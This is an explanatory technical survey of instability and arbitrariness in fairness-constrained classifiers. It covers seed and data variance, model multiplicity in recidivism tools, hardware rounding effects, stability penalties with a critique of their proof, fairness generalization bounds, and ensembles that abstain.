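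Long and colleagues kept the training data fixed and varied only the random seed. The proposition and the cutoff example do not depend on the source of the disagreement, so both also apply when the data change. The measurements give only a lower limit on the total disagreement among the fairness-corrected models, because decisions about any person vary at least as much when both the sample and the seed change as they do, on average, when only the seed changes.

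How much the constraint adds is less certain. Ordinary models may look steady across seeds but vary when the training data change, as a logistic regression solved to its single optimum does. Compared with such a baseline, any randomness in the fairness method looks like a large increase in instability. Redrawing the training records for both ordinary and constrained models would measure the increase properly, but Long and colleagues did not do this. They did suggest studying fairness methods whose training involves no randomness.

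### Different runs change different people

Another way to judge a fairness correction is to look at whose decisions it changes. In *When mitigating bias is unfair*, Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023) trained one ordinary neural network on each of five datasets, then used several methods to produce fair replacements, tuned to reach similar accuracy and fairness. They recorded everyone whose decision differed between the ordinary model and its replacement.

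The methods changed decisions for different people. On every dataset, fewer than 9% of the people affected by at least one method were affected by all of them. The methods also equalised acceptance rates at different levels. On Adult, one method accepted about 17% of people and another about 9%, although both accepted men and women at nearly equal rates. More than a third of the changes that exponentiated gradient made on Adult worked against closing the gap, by accepting men whom the ordinary model had rejected or rejecting women whom the ordinary model had accepted. Such changes may still help accuracy, but they would be hard to justify to the women concerned.

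Krco and colleagues then ran each method ten times on the same data. The table shows the share of test records whose decision changed, first in an average run and then in all ten runs:

| Method | Adult, average run | Adult, all ten runs | COMPAS, average run | COMPAS, all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned fair representations | 11.7% | 2.4% | 24.5% | 3.3% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 11.6% | 4.2% | 16.5% | 1.5% |
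| Exponentiated gradient | 18.9% | 0.06% | 31.1% | 29.7% |
| Separate group thresholds | 8.6% | 8.5% | 16.0% | 13.5% |
| Reject option classification | 11.2% | 11.2% | 13.6% | 13.6% |

The learned fair representations method transforms the features to hide group membership before training. Adversarial debiasing trains a second model to guess a person's group and penalises the classifier when the guesses succeed. Both rely on randomly initialised training, and most of the people they affected in one run were not affected in all the others. On Adult, exponentiated gradient changed almost nobody's decision consistently across all ten runs, but on COMPAS it changed the decisions of nearly the same people every time, so a method's stability on one dataset is a poor guide to its stability on another.

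Requiring a change in all ten runs is a strict test. If a method changed each member of a fixed group with a probability of 85% in every run, it would change only about 20% of them in all ten, close to the result for learned fair representations on Adult. The low figures therefore show that the selection is partly random, but not that it is wholly random.

The last two methods in the table adjust the decisions of a finished model, and all ten runs used the same model. Reject option classification involves no randomness, so its perfect stability follows from the design of the experiment. A new training sample would change the underlying scores, and therefore which people are near the threshold. A stable correction can also be large. On a Dutch census dataset, reject option classification changed the decisions for 47.7% of people, and they were the same people in every run.

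### Models that agree more than they have to

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found much less disagreement when they studied RisCanvi, a risk assessment tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009. They built a dataset of about 17,500 releases between 2010 and 2019 and trained simple scoring models, which add up whole-number points for features such as past violence or level of education. They required that a worse value of any feature never lower the risk score. They then searched the models that were nearly as good as the best one they found for those with the smallest gaps in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality.

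The search found 78 models, whose points for many features differed considerably. Two randomly chosen models had a 91% probability of agreeing about a randomly chosen person in the test set, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people. The models mostly disagreed about people whose scores were close to the threshold.

Singh and Castillo compared the 91% with the lowest agreement that is mathematically possible. Suppose K models have an average error rate L on a dataset, and write μ = K·L for the average number of models that are wrong about a person, and δ for the fractional part of μ. Then

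$$\text{average self-consistency}\ \ge\ 1-\frac{\mu(K-\mu)-\delta(1-\delta)}{K(K-1)/2}$$

If r of the K models are wrong about a person, the other K − r are right, so r(K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. For a given error rate, total disagreement is largest when errors are spread evenly, so that about μ models misjudge each person. The plain scoring models in the study were wrong about roughly 35% of the test set. With K = 78, μ is 27.3, and pairs of models are guaranteed to agree on only about 54% of people on average.

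The observed agreement was far higher because the models tended to misjudge the same people, but in the construction behind Proposition 3.1 the models' errors do not overlap until every person has been misjudged once. Overlap is natural when outcomes are noisy, since almost any reasonable model will misjudge a person with a low-risk file who reoffends. Because models can agree by making the same errors, high agreement does not show that they are accurate.

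Singh and Castillo suggest that their fairness and monotonicity requirements may have increased agreement by narrowing the choice of models. This seems to contradict Long and colleagues only because the two results use different accuracy standards. Singh and Castillo kept models within a fixed distance in accuracy of the best model they had found before considering fairness. That model already met the monotonicity requirement, so the fairness requirement could only remove models from the set. In Long and colleagues' cutoff example, the fairness constraint rules out the most accurate classifier, leaving a comparison between the best of those that remain. This lowers the accuracy standard and lets in models that would not otherwise have qualified. A developer who accepts a loss of accuracy for the sake of fairness is in the situation Long and colleagues describe.

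The 91% comes from conditions that favour agreement. All 78 models were linear and learned from the same training records, while Cooper and colleagues used more flexible models and resampled the data. Singh and Castillo also found their models by searching from ten starting points, so they may have missed an acceptable model that reverses a particular prisoner's rating.

When the models disagree about a prisoner, Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models assigns, on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Compared with the plain scoring models, this policy cut the false positive rate on the test set from 43.0% to 27.8% and raised the false negative rate from 17.0% to 31.1%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy rates for people who did and did not reoffend, stayed at about 70%. The policy makes the public, rather than prisoners,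 bear the consequences of the models' disagreement, and a government would have to decide whether to accept that.

### The same model on different hardware

Decisions can change even when nobody retrains the model, because computers round numbers as they calculate and the rounding varies with the processor and settings. Only people whose scores lie closer to the threshold than the rounding error can get a different decision.

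*Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) measured this on four public tasks covering income, employment, mortgage lending and hospital readmission. One of the classifiers was a language model with 4 billion parameters. With strict 32-bit arithmetic, none of its 204,204 decisions differed from the 64-bit reference on any of three graphics processors. A common faster setting, which rounds more coarsely, changed 41 decisions on one Nvidia processor and 39 on another. Of the people affected on either processor, 38% were affected on both.

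These changes did not affect the outcome of any fairness audit under the tests that Zhang and Chu had fixed in advance. In the closest case, where they weighted the survey data to represent the population, the gap between men's and women's selection rates on the income task rose from 0.04999 to 0.0501 on one processor and 0.0503 on the other, just over their tolerance of 0.05.

Coarser 8-bit formats, which companies use to run models more cheaply, had larger effects, changing up to 4.1% of the smaller model's decisions on a task. On the employment task, the 8-bit version of a 24-billion-parameter model selected 54% of people instead of 45%. The gap in selection rates between men and women fell from 0.057 to 0.042, so the model passed an audit it had previously failed. When Zhang and Chu made both versions select the same number of people, the gap was 0.054 and the audit failed again, so the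 8-bit version had passed largely because it selected more people. No arithmetic setting changed a verdict under the 80 percent rule.

The rounding effects are much smaller than those of retraining, but they leave a minimum level of arbitrariness even if a developer trains only one model and never updates it.

### Whether disagreement reaches the final decision

In many settings a person makes the final decision and may not follow the score. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested this at a highly selective US university during its 2022 admissions cycle. They trained two models of the same type to predict admission from past applications, one on the 2020–21 cycle and the other on that cycle and the one before it. The models performed similarly overall, with areas under the curve (a standard measure of how well a model ranks people)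 of 0.869 and 0.878.

The two models gave 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants a different score on a ten-point scale, and the scores differed by 1.49 points on average. Disagreement was most common in the middle of the scale. This comparison directly measures the effect of changing the training data, but the added year also brought in a different pool of applicants, so the disagreement reflects more than sampling noise. A ten-point scale also leaves more room for disagreement than a yes-or-no decision.

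For each application, Lee and colleagues randomly chose which of two models' scores the admissions officers would see, without telling them which model it came from. If the officers followed the scores closely, applicants would do better when the higher of their two scores was shown. Among the 14,305 applicants whose scores differed, showing the higher one raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33), which is not distinguishable from zero. The effect was not consistently larger when the two scores were further apart.

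Lee and colleagues offer two explanations that their data cannot separate. The officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have used it but ignored modest differences. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, and officers also read essays and recommendation letters. A lender that automatically rejects everyone below a cutoff has no such human review, so when models disagree about whether an applicant clears the cutoff, the choice of model decides the outcome.

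The result also offers limited reassurance because few applicants get in. Only about 4.2% of the applicants with two different scores were admitted, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to +1.1 percentage points. The data are therefore compatible with no effect, but also with the higher score raising an applicant's chance of admission by about a quarter.

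## Adding a stability penalty to a fair classifier

To make fair classifiers less sensitive to their training data, Huang and Vishnoi add a term to the training objective that keeps the classifier's weights small. They start from ERM with a fairness constraint:

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(f,s_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Omega_S(f)\le 0$$

S is the training set, and Ω_S is a convex function that measures how far f is from meeting the fairness requirement on S. Zafar and colleagues' limit on the covariance is one example. The new problem has the same constraint and a longer objective:

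$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(f,s_i)+\lambda\lVert f\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Omega(f)\le 0$$

For a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products, ‖f‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Kernel classifiers have a similar measure of size. The penalty is much older than the fairness literature, and some fair classification methods already used it for other reasons. Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff proved in 2002 that adding it makes ordinary ERM stable, and Huang and Vishnoi extended their argument to problems with a constraint.

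Without the penalty, very different weights can have almost the same average loss, so a small change in the data can move the best weights a long way. The penalty makes the objective curve upwards in every direction around a single lowest point, so a small change in the data moves that point only a little.

### What the theorem guarantees

A learning algorithm has uniform stability β if replacing any one record in any training set changes the loss on any example by at most β. This is a worst-case bound. Prediction stability is the probability that two classifiers trained on datasets that differ in one record give a random person different decisions.

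The theorem needs a convex loss and two constants. The first, σ, limits how fast the loss can change with the score, and it equals 1 for logistic regression. The second, κ, is the length of the longest feature vector. With these, Huang and Vishnoi prove that the penalised algorithm has uniform stability

$$\beta=\frac{\sigma^2\kappa^2}{\lambda N}$$

The proof compares g, the classifier trained on S, with g′, the classifier trained on a set S′ that differs from S in one record. F_S and F_S′ denote the two penalised objectives, and d denotes the distance ‖g − g′‖.

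1. Because of the penalty, moving a distance d away from the minimiser raises the objective by at least λd². So F_S(g′) exceeds F_S(g) by at least λd², and F_S′(g) exceeds F_S′(g′) by at least λd².
2. Add the two inequalities. The N − 1 shared records cancel, and so do the penalties. Only the losses on the old and the new record remain, each divided by N.
3. Two classifiers a distance d apart give any person scores that differ by at most κd, and losses that differ by at most σκd. The remaining terms therefore add up to at most 2σκd/N.
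4. It follows that 2λd² ≤ 2σκd/N, so d is at most σκ/(λN). Scores change by at most κd and losses by at most σκd, which gives the stated bound.

The classifier accepts people with a score of at least 0, so the bound on score changes means that replacing one record can only reverse the decision for someone whose score is within σκ²/(λN) of 0. Huang and Vishnoi prove prediction stability with a separate lemma, which assumes that any change in a score produces a proportional change in the loss. That assumption fails for the loss of a support vector machine, which is zero for every score far enough on the correct side of 0. The proof of the score bound does not need the lemma because it limits score changes directly.

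Stability alone is easy to achieve, since a classifier that rejects everyone never changes. The theorem therefore also limits the cost in accuracy. Let f* be the fair classifier with the lowest risk, and suppose its norm is at most B. Then the expected risk of the trained classifier exceeds that of f* by at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2\kappa^2}{\lambda N}+\lambda B^2$$

The first term arises because a stable algorithm's risk is, on average, at most β above its training loss. The second arises because g minimises the penalised loss, so its training loss is at most that of f* plus λB².

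A larger λ shrinks the first term and raises the second. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives

$$\lambda=\frac{\sigma\kappa}{B\sqrt N}$$

at which the two terms are equal and add up to 2σκB/√N. Nobody knows B in advance, so the formula is a guide to how λ should shrink as the dataset grows, and a developer would still choose its value on held-out data.

### The bound with real numbers

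Huang and Vishnoi tested the method on 45,222 records from Adult. They set aside 20% as a test set and trained on random samples of 75% of the rest, so N is about 27,100. If λ = 0.02 and σ = κ = 1, replacing one record changes any loss by at most 1/(0.02 × 27,100) ≈ 0.0018. Only people whose predicted probability is between about 49.95% and 50.05% could then get a different decision.

The value of κ depends on how the programmer codes the features. If someone's record has ten yes/no columns set to 1, κ² is at least 10, and the bound is at least ten times weaker than it would be with κ = 1.

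With B = 1, the formula gives an optimal λ of 0.006, which limits the excess risk to at most 0.012, compared with 0.022 at λ = 0.02. λ = 0.02 would be optimal only if B were about 0.3, and a classifier with B that small gives everyone a probability between about 42% and 58%. By this measure, most of the penalties in the experiment were stronger than necessary, increasing stability but loosening the risk bound.

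The experiment compares random samples, which differ in far more than one record. About a quarter of the records in one 75% sample are missing from the other, which amounts to about 6,800 replacements. Adding up 0.0018 for each gives a bound of 0.25/λ = 12.5, whatever the size of the dataset. This bound is uninformative because the penalty already guarantees a smaller one. A classifier that gives everyone a score of 0 satisfies the covariance constraint and has a logistic loss of 0.69, so the trained classifier's penalty λ‖g‖² cannot exceed 0.69. Its norm is therefore at most 5.9, and with κ = 1, the losses of any two classifiers from this procedure on the same person differ by at most 5.9.

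The sum is so large because it assumes that every replacement is the worst possible one and that all of them shift the classifier in the same direction. In random samples, most of the changes cancel out. A less pessimistic calculation compares each classifier with the one trained on all 36,200 available records. In a typical 75% sample, the average gradient of the loss differs from the average over all records by at most √(0.25/N) ≈ 0.003. Dividing by 2λ bounds the distance between the two classifiers at 0.076. Two classifiers trained on different samples are then at most about 0.15 apart on average, which can reverse decisions only for people with predicted probabilities between roughly 46% and 54%. The penalty should therefore help in the experiment's setting, although the published theorem does not cover that setting.

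According to *Algorithmic Stability I* (2026), uniform stability limits the gap between training loss and risk only on average over training sets, so the gap for a particular training set may be larger. For a guarantee that holds with high probability, Huang and Vishnoi use a theorem from Vitaly Feldman and Jan Vondrák's *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2018). With the numbers above and 95% confidence, the risk exceeds the training loss by at most 1.1. A classifier that gives everyone a 50% probability has a loss of only 0.69, so the guarantee is uninformative at this sample size.

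### When the constraint moves with the data

Step 1 of the proof has a gap. Moving away from g is guaranteed to raise the objective only if the new classifier also satisfies the constraint, since a classifier that violates it may well have a lower loss than g. So the proof requires g′ to satisfy the constraint of S, and g to satisfy the constraint of S′.

Huang and Vishnoi first define the constraint Ω_S as depending on the training set S, but they then drop the subscript, and their proof uses a single feasible set for both classifiers. Zafar and colleagues' covariance is an average over the training records, so replacing one record slightly shifts the boundary of the feasible set, and g′ may fall just outside the set allowed for S.

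The theorem does hold if the constraint stays the same at every retraining, for instance because a developer always computes it from the same separate reference sample. It also holds if the constraint does not bind, because both classifiers are then ordinary penalised minimisers. The constraint may not have bound in some of the experiments, because Huang and Vishnoi kept the covariance limit at 0.1 for every λ. The covariance uses scores, so halving every score halves the covariance without changing any decision. A larger λ shrinks the scores, which makes the limit easier to meet.

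A simple repair to the proof gives a weaker bound. Suppose that every classifier allowed under one training set has a neighbour at distance ρ that the other training set allows. Repeating the proof with these neighbours leaves an extra term proportional to ρ, and the bound on d² becomes roughly ρ/λ. If ρ is about 1/N, the bound on d is about 1/√(λN), or 0.04 in the example instead of 0.0018. A sharper argument may recover the faster rate.

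The gap is easier to close when fairness is a penalty with a fixed weight η. If the penalty is the signed covariance, replacing a record leaves a term of at most 3ηκd/N after the cancellation in step 2, so d is at most κ(σ + 1.5η)/(λN). Huang and Vishnoi argue that their guarantee carries over between the constrained and penalised forms, since for every constrained problem some η gives the same solution. But that η also depends on the training set, so the problem returns when a developer fixes the constraint and lets η adjust.

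Later work supplies parts of a full proof. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, measured how far one record can move a fairness score when the classifier and the group sizes stay the same. The gap in acceptance rates moves by at most

$$\frac{1}{n_0+2}+\frac{1}{n_1+2}$$

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of records in the two groups. With groups of 18,000 and 9,000 that is less than 0.0002, but with a group of 100 it is about 0.01. For equalised odds, the smallest combination of group and outcome sets the limit. If only 1,000 women in the data have high incomes, one record can move the score by up to 0.002.

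Even if the score shifts only slightly, the feasible set may still move a lot. Barthakur and Chamon (2025), in *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*, measure the greatest distance from any classifier that nearly satisfies the constraints to the closest one that satisfies them exactly. This distance can be infinite if a slight relaxation lets in very different classifiers, and limiting the size of the weights is one way to keep it finite. They use it to bound the difference between the best achievable loss in the population and the value that a training sample gives, but their result does not limit how far the trained classifier itself moves.

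*Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2025) builds on hypothesis set stability, a related idea from Foster and colleagues (2019) about how much a whole set of candidate classifiers changes with the data. *AL-CoLe* (2025) stresses that a theory of constrained learning must also bound how badly the trained model violates the constraints on new data. None of these results establishes uniform stability for a fair classifier whose constraint comes from its own training set.

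### The experiment on Adult

Huang and Vishnoi added the penalty to the methods of Zafar and colleagues, Kamishima and colleagues, and Goel, Yaghini and Faltings (2018), the last of which adds the logarithms of estimated acceptance rates to the loss. For each of six values of λ from 0 to 0.05, they trained on 50 random samples and evaluated all the classifiers on the same test set of about 9,000 people. Differences between test sets therefore do not contribute to the spread, whereas they did in Friedler and colleagues' benchmark. The table gives the average statistical rate, with its standard deviation over the 50 training sets in brackets, and the average accuracy at λ = 0 and λ = 0.05.

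| Method and attribute | λ = 0 | λ = 0.02 | λ = 0.05 | Accuracy, λ = 0 | Accuracy, λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zafar, race | 0.577 (0.031) | 0.686 (0.015) | 0.761 (0.012) | 84.4% | 83.8% |
| Zafar, sex | 0.331 (0.041) | 0.495 (0.009) | 0.469 (0.009) | 84.4% | 83.6% |
| Kamishima, race | 0.571 (0.019) | 0.302 (0.011) | 0.298 (0.015) | 85.0% | 83.5% |
| Kamishima, sex | 0.266 (0.011) | 0.165 (0.008) | 0.128 (0.005) | 85.0% | 83.5% |
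| Goel, race | 0.558 (0.020) | 0.690 (0.017) | 0.753 (0.013) | 84.9% | 83.5% |
| Goel, sex | 0.275 (0.010) | 0.242 (0.004) | 0.234 (0.008) | 85.0% | 83.9% |

The Zafar method on sex improved most, with the standard deviation of its statistical rate falling from 4.1 points to about 1. Huang and Vishnoi also counted how many people in the test set got different decisions from two classifiers trained on different samples. The average fell from 70 people (about 0.8% of the test set) without the penalty to 25 (0.3%) at λ = 0.02. The penalty could cut this number by about half for all three methods.

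The largest loss of accuracy was 1.5 points. About three-quarters of the people in Adult have low incomes, so predicting a low income for everyone is already about 75% accurate. A fall from 85.0% to 83.5% therefore removes roughly 15% of the improvement over that baseline.

Both instability figures are probably too low for a developer who collects new data. Any two of the 75% samples share most of their records, so they differ about half as much as two separate samples of the same size would. Separate samples might therefore produce about twice as many reversals and twice the spread, with or without the penalty.

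The penalty is not designed to produce parity, and its effect on the statistical rate depended on the method. On race, the rate rose with λ for the Zafar and Goel methods. For the Kamishima method it fell from 0.571 to 0.298, while its standard deviation fell only from 1.9 points to 1.5, so the rate became less steady relative to its average. A developer who looked only at the number of changed decisions would see an improvement, although the classifier had become much less equal.

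One possible reason is that shrinking the weights pulls everyone's predicted probability toward the average, which is about 25% on Adult, so fewer people reach 50%. When fewer people clear a threshold, the ratio between groups often falls. Suppose two groups have bell-shaped scores and the second group's average is half a standard deviation lower. A threshold half a standard deviation above the first group's average accepts 31% of the first group and 16% of the second, a ratio of 0.51. Raising the threshold by one standard deviation lowers those rates to 6.7% and 2.3%, a ratio of 0.34. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the rate moved the other way for two of the methods on race.

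No setting reached the 0.8 threshold, and the highest average was 0.761, for the Zafar method on race. Raising λ did not always reduce the number of changed decisions. For the Zafar method on sex, λ = 0.03 gave better accuracy, parity and stability than λ = 0.05, so a developer has to test several values and check all three measures.

### Guarantees for the fairness score itself

Uniform stability limits changes in the loss, so a fairness constraint needs a separate guarantee that it will hold on new people. Laakom and colleagues call it fairness overfitting when the gap between groups is small on the training data but larger on other data. They trained neural networks on COMPAS with ordinary ERM and with three fairness penalties. All four methods overfitted, most of all on small training sets, and the difference between the training and test gaps was twice as large with some of the penalties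 as with ERM.

Their theoretical bound depends on two quantities. The first is how much information the trained model carries about its training records, which is low if other records would have produced much the same model. The second is the sum of 1/(n₀ + 2) and 1/(n₁ + 2), which for a fixed n₀ + n₁ is smallest when the groups are equal in size. They therefore made a simple change to training, so that each batch contains equal numbers from both groups. The table shows the average gap in acceptance rates between men and women on COMPAS test data, in percentage points, for the three penalties.

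| Penalty | 250 records | 250, balanced batches | 2,500 records | 2,500, balanced batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the gap itself | 5.6 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| On statistical dependence between prediction and sex | 10.1 | 5.9 | 9.8 | 0.8 |
| Kamishima and colleagues' | 12.8 | 10.6 | 13.6 | 12.6 |

Balancing the batches nearly removed the gap for two of the penalties and barely helped the third. Overfitting explains only part of the improvement. The second penalty's gap stayed near 10 points as the training set grew tenfold, whereas a gap due to overfitting would have shrunk. Balanced batches also give the smaller group more weight in training, which probably accounts for much of the improvement.

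Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers*, put the guarantee into the training objective. Their approach starts with a probability distribution over classifiers chosen before seeing the data, and training shifts it towards classifiers that do well. KL measures the size of the shift. For a classifier that draws one model at random for each decision, a bound they generalise from Oneto and colleagues (2020) limits the true gap to the training gap plus one term per group:

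$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}+\ln(4\sqrt{n_k}/q)}{2n_k}}$$

Here n_k is the number of records from group k and q is the accepted probability of failure. Even at the minimum KL of zero, with q = 0.05, a group of 9,000 records adds 2.2 points and a group of 100 adds 18. The guarantee is nearly useless for small groups, and no training method can change that, because the data contain too little information about them.

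Bastian and colleagues derive a tighter bound and extend it to a fixed majority vote, which always gives the same person the same decision. The extension is difficult because the fairness gap is a difference between group rates. Bounding it requires both a lower and an upper limit on each group's rate, and the standard argument for majority votes gives only an upper limit. Bastian and colleagues then train the classifier by minimising a combination of the bounds on error and on the fairness gap, so training also produces guarantees for both. Most earlier guarantees apply only after training, so they do not influence which classifier the algorithm picks.

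A certificate of this kind limits the gap on the population for whatever sample the developer draws, but not how many individual decisions change between samples.

### Fairness under other distributions

Another approach looks for one classifier that stays fair when the population changes, rather than a more stable learning algorithm. In *Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data*, Mandal, Deng and colleagues (2020) took a classifier produced by an existing pre-processing method, with a fairness gap of at most 0.02 on COMPAS. They then raised the gap to at least 0.2 by reweighting the same records, although the distribution of each feature looked almost unchanged.

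They want a classifier whose gap stays below a limit ε under every possible weighting of the training records, and whose worst weighted loss is as low as possible. They set this up as a game in which an adversary looks for the weights that make the current classifier least fair, and the learner adjusts. The final classifier averages the learner's choices over all rounds. The theorem guarantees a gap of at most 2ε under every weighting.

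Requiring a gap of at most 2ε under every weighting is very strict. A weighting can put all its weight on any one man and any one woman, and the gap is then the difference between their chances of acceptance. No man's chance can therefore differ from any woman's by more than 2ε, so the classifier must treat everyone almost alike. The guarantee also requires on the order of n/ε² rounds, or about 500,000 for 1,280 training records and ε = 0.05. The experiments used five rounds for acceptance rates and ten for error rates, so they test a practical method inspired by the theorem.

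Mandal and colleagues also test a milder requirement, in which each record's weight can vary by a fraction ε around its equal share while the groups' total weights stay fixed. If a classifier accepts half of each group, weights within 10% can push one group's acceptance rate up to 55% and the other's down to 45%. A 5-point shift is about one standard error of sampling noise for a group of 100 but ten standard errors for a group of 10,000, so the method guards large groups against much larger shifts than a new sample would produce.

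On four datasets of about 2,000 records each, their classifier's fairness worsened more slowly than that of three existing methods as the allowed change in weights grew, and the difference was significant on most of the datasets. Accuracy on the original data fell by up to 5% to 10%, compared with at most 1.5 points for the stability penalty on Adult. On ordinary test data, the fairness gap was almost the same as for the other methods, except on COMPAS, where it differed by up to 12%. The method gives up more accuracy to protect against a change in the population, so a lender whose applicants stay the same would gain little from it.

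Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, study how a classifier's overall acceptance rate changes with the mix of groups in the population. If a classifier accepts 80% of one group and 40% of the other, its overall rate falls from 80% to 40% as the second group's share of the population rises from 0 to 100%. The largest possible change equals the gap between the two groups' acceptance rates, so the overall rate is independent of the mix exactly when the two groups' rates are equal. They distinguish this from algorithmic stability because their classifier is fixed and only the population varies. *Hidden Disparities in Ranking* (2026) applies the same definition to recommendation systems.

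Their method trains 30 logistic regressions, each on data weighted to represent a different mix, and combines them so that the overall acceptance rate stays close to a chosen target for every mix. They prove that a combination that meets this constraint on a sample of n records also nearly meets it in the population, with an error that shrinks as 1/√n. Unlike Huang and Vishnoi's proof, this result covers a constraint computed from data, but it does not address how much the classifier changes from sample to sample.

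On Adult and COMPAS, the combined classifier stayed closer to its target across mixes than any alternative. It lost more accuracy than the other methods on Adult when the aim was equal acceptance rates and the settings were strictest. Taturyan and colleagues also trained on census data from California and tested on 11 other states. Their classifier again stayed closest to the target, but its acceptance rate varied with the share of white residents because the states differ in more than their racial mix.

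## Averaging many models and declining to decide

Huang and Vishnoi's penalty makes a single classifier more stable. A developer can also train many classifiers and combine their outputs, so that the quirks of any one training run affect decisions less. The standard method is bootstrap aggregation, or bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. The developer draws B bootstrap samples from the training records, trains a model on each, and gives each new person the models' majority decision.

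Suppose 70% of the models a lender could train would accept a certain applicant. If the lender trains one model, it rejects her 30% of the time, but if it takes the majority vote of 51 independently trained models, it rejects her only about 0.1% of the time. Voting helps much less for an applicant whom 52% of the models would accept, because the majority of 51 models still rejects her about 39% of the time. The majority vote also gives the same decision whether the models split 26 to 25 or agree unanimously.

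Bagged models are not independent, because all the bootstrap samples come from the same training records. If those records include unusually many young people who defaulted, most of the bootstrap samples will too. Bagging therefore removes only part of the dependence on the training records, and a developer who collects new records may still get different votes.

### Abstaining when the models disagree

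Cooper and colleagues add the option of abstaining. Their algorithm trains B models on bootstrap samples, counts their votes on a person's case and computes self-consistency, the probability that two of the models agree. If self-consistency reaches a threshold κ, the algorithm returns the majority decision. Otherwise it abstains and leaves the case to someone else.

They illustrate the algorithm with 101 models and κ = 0.75. If B₀ models vote one way and B₁ the other, the algorithm decides only if

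$$1-\frac{2B_0B_1}{101\times 100}\ \ge\ 0.75,\quad\text{that is,}\quad B_0B_1\le 1262.5$$

At least 87 of the 101 models must agree to reach κ = 0.75. A vote of 87 to 14 gives a self-consistency of 0.759, while 86 to 15 gives only 0.745. As the number of models grows, the required majority approaches (1 + √(2κ − 1))/2, which is about 85% for κ = 0.75 and 95% for κ = 0.9.

Cooper and colleagues test two versions. The simple ensemble applies the rule to 101 ordinary models. The super ensemble applies it to 101 bagged classifiers, each made of 51 models on the smaller datasets and 15 to 41 on the larger ones.

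The super ensemble abstains far less often because bagging turns a modest majority into near-unanimity. If 60% of single forests predict a high income for a person, the simple ensemble abstains, because it needs 87 of its 101 forests to agree. If the forests were independent, the majority of 51 of them would predict a high income about 93% of the time, so the super ensemble would decide. On this calculation, the simple ensemble abstains when between 14% and 86% of single forests predict a high income, and the super ensemble only when between about 42% and 58% do. The super ensemble's real range is wider, because the forests inside one bag share a resample of the data.

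Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2022) proposed a different rule in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*. As Cooper and colleagues describe it, their ensemble abstains when it cannot reliably identify the majority decision. If 551 of 1,001 models accept an applicant, self-consistency is only 0.505, but the majority is statistically clear, so a rule of this kind accepts her. Cooper and colleagues object that a reliable majority can still be arbitrary. The dispute is partly about what "arbitrary" means. Almost any other set of 1,001 models trained the same way would also accept this applicant, so chance in training no longer decides her case, but her file gives little support for either decision. The same objection applies in part to the super ensemble, which can decide a person's case when single forests split 60 to 40.

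Cooper and colleagues prove that abstaining can only raise self-consistency, but they count an abstention as agreeing with both decisions. If 40 of 101 ensembles accept a person, 20 reject her and 41 abstain, her self-consistency is 0.84. Among the 60 ensembles that decide, it is 0.55. An algorithm that always abstained would score 1. When Cooper and colleagues repeatedly resampled the data and rebuilt the ensemble, almost everyone had a self-consistency of 1. But a person who gets a loan from one ensemble and a referral from another would not regard the two results as the same, although this measure counts them as agreeing.

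### Who gets a decision

The table gives results for random forests, in percent. The error rates of the ensembles cover only the people who received a decision.

| Data and group | Error, one forest | Error, simple | No decision, simple | Error, super | No decision, super |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old Adult, women | 9.0 | 4.2 | 11.2 | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Old Adult, men | 21.2 | 10.7 | 28.4 | 17.3 | 5.4 |
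| COMPAS, non-white | 36.9 | 23.3 | 53.9 | 32.3 | 10.6 |
| COMPAS, white | 35.9 | 23.9 | 53.6 | 30.2 | 10.8 |
| New York mortgages, Hispanic or Latino | 19.1 | 5.8 | 33.9 | 13.7 | 9.5 |
| New York mortgages, others | 18.0 | 6.3 | 30.3 | 12.7 | 8.1 |

The mortgage data are home loan applications from 2017, which American lenders must report by law. Cooper and colleagues released a toolkit for using them, partly because the usual fairness datasets are small.

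On Old Adult, single forests misclassify 17% of all people. The simple ensemble misclassifies 8% of the people it decides, and the super ensemble 14%. The error is close to 40% among the people on whom the simple ensemble abstains. This supports the algorithm's basic idea, since the ensemble is abstaining on people whom a classifier judges badly.

It also means that much of the fall in error from 17% to 8% comes from leaving out hard cases. The simple ensemble abstains on about 23% of the people in Old Adult. If whoever takes over those cases also errs on 40% of them, the error over everyone is 0.77 × 8% + 0.23 × 40%, or about 15%, which is only about two percentage points better than a single forest. On COMPAS, a court using the simple ensemble would have no prediction for more than half of the defendants.

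On Old Adult, abstention is more common for men, as expected from their lower self-consistency, and it also depends on income. The published figures imply that the simple ensemble abstains on about 41% of high earners of either sex, but on only 7% of low-earning women and 23% of low-earning men. If a bank used such a classifier to find creditworthy customers, those customers would be the most likely to wait for a manual review.

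Cooper and colleagues argue that unequal abstention is uncommon, and that it can be reasonable because the alternative is to judge one group less accurately and more arbitrarily. But their mortgage results contain several moderate differences, all with more abstention on minority applicants. With decision trees, the simple ensemble abstained on 40% of Hispanic or Latino applicants in Texas and 33% of other applicants. In New York it abstained on 47% of non-white applicants and 41% of white ones. Whether this harms the applicants depends on the loan officer who takes over. A careful officer may serve them better than the model would, but a slow or prejudiced one would disadvantage a larger share of minority applicants than of others.

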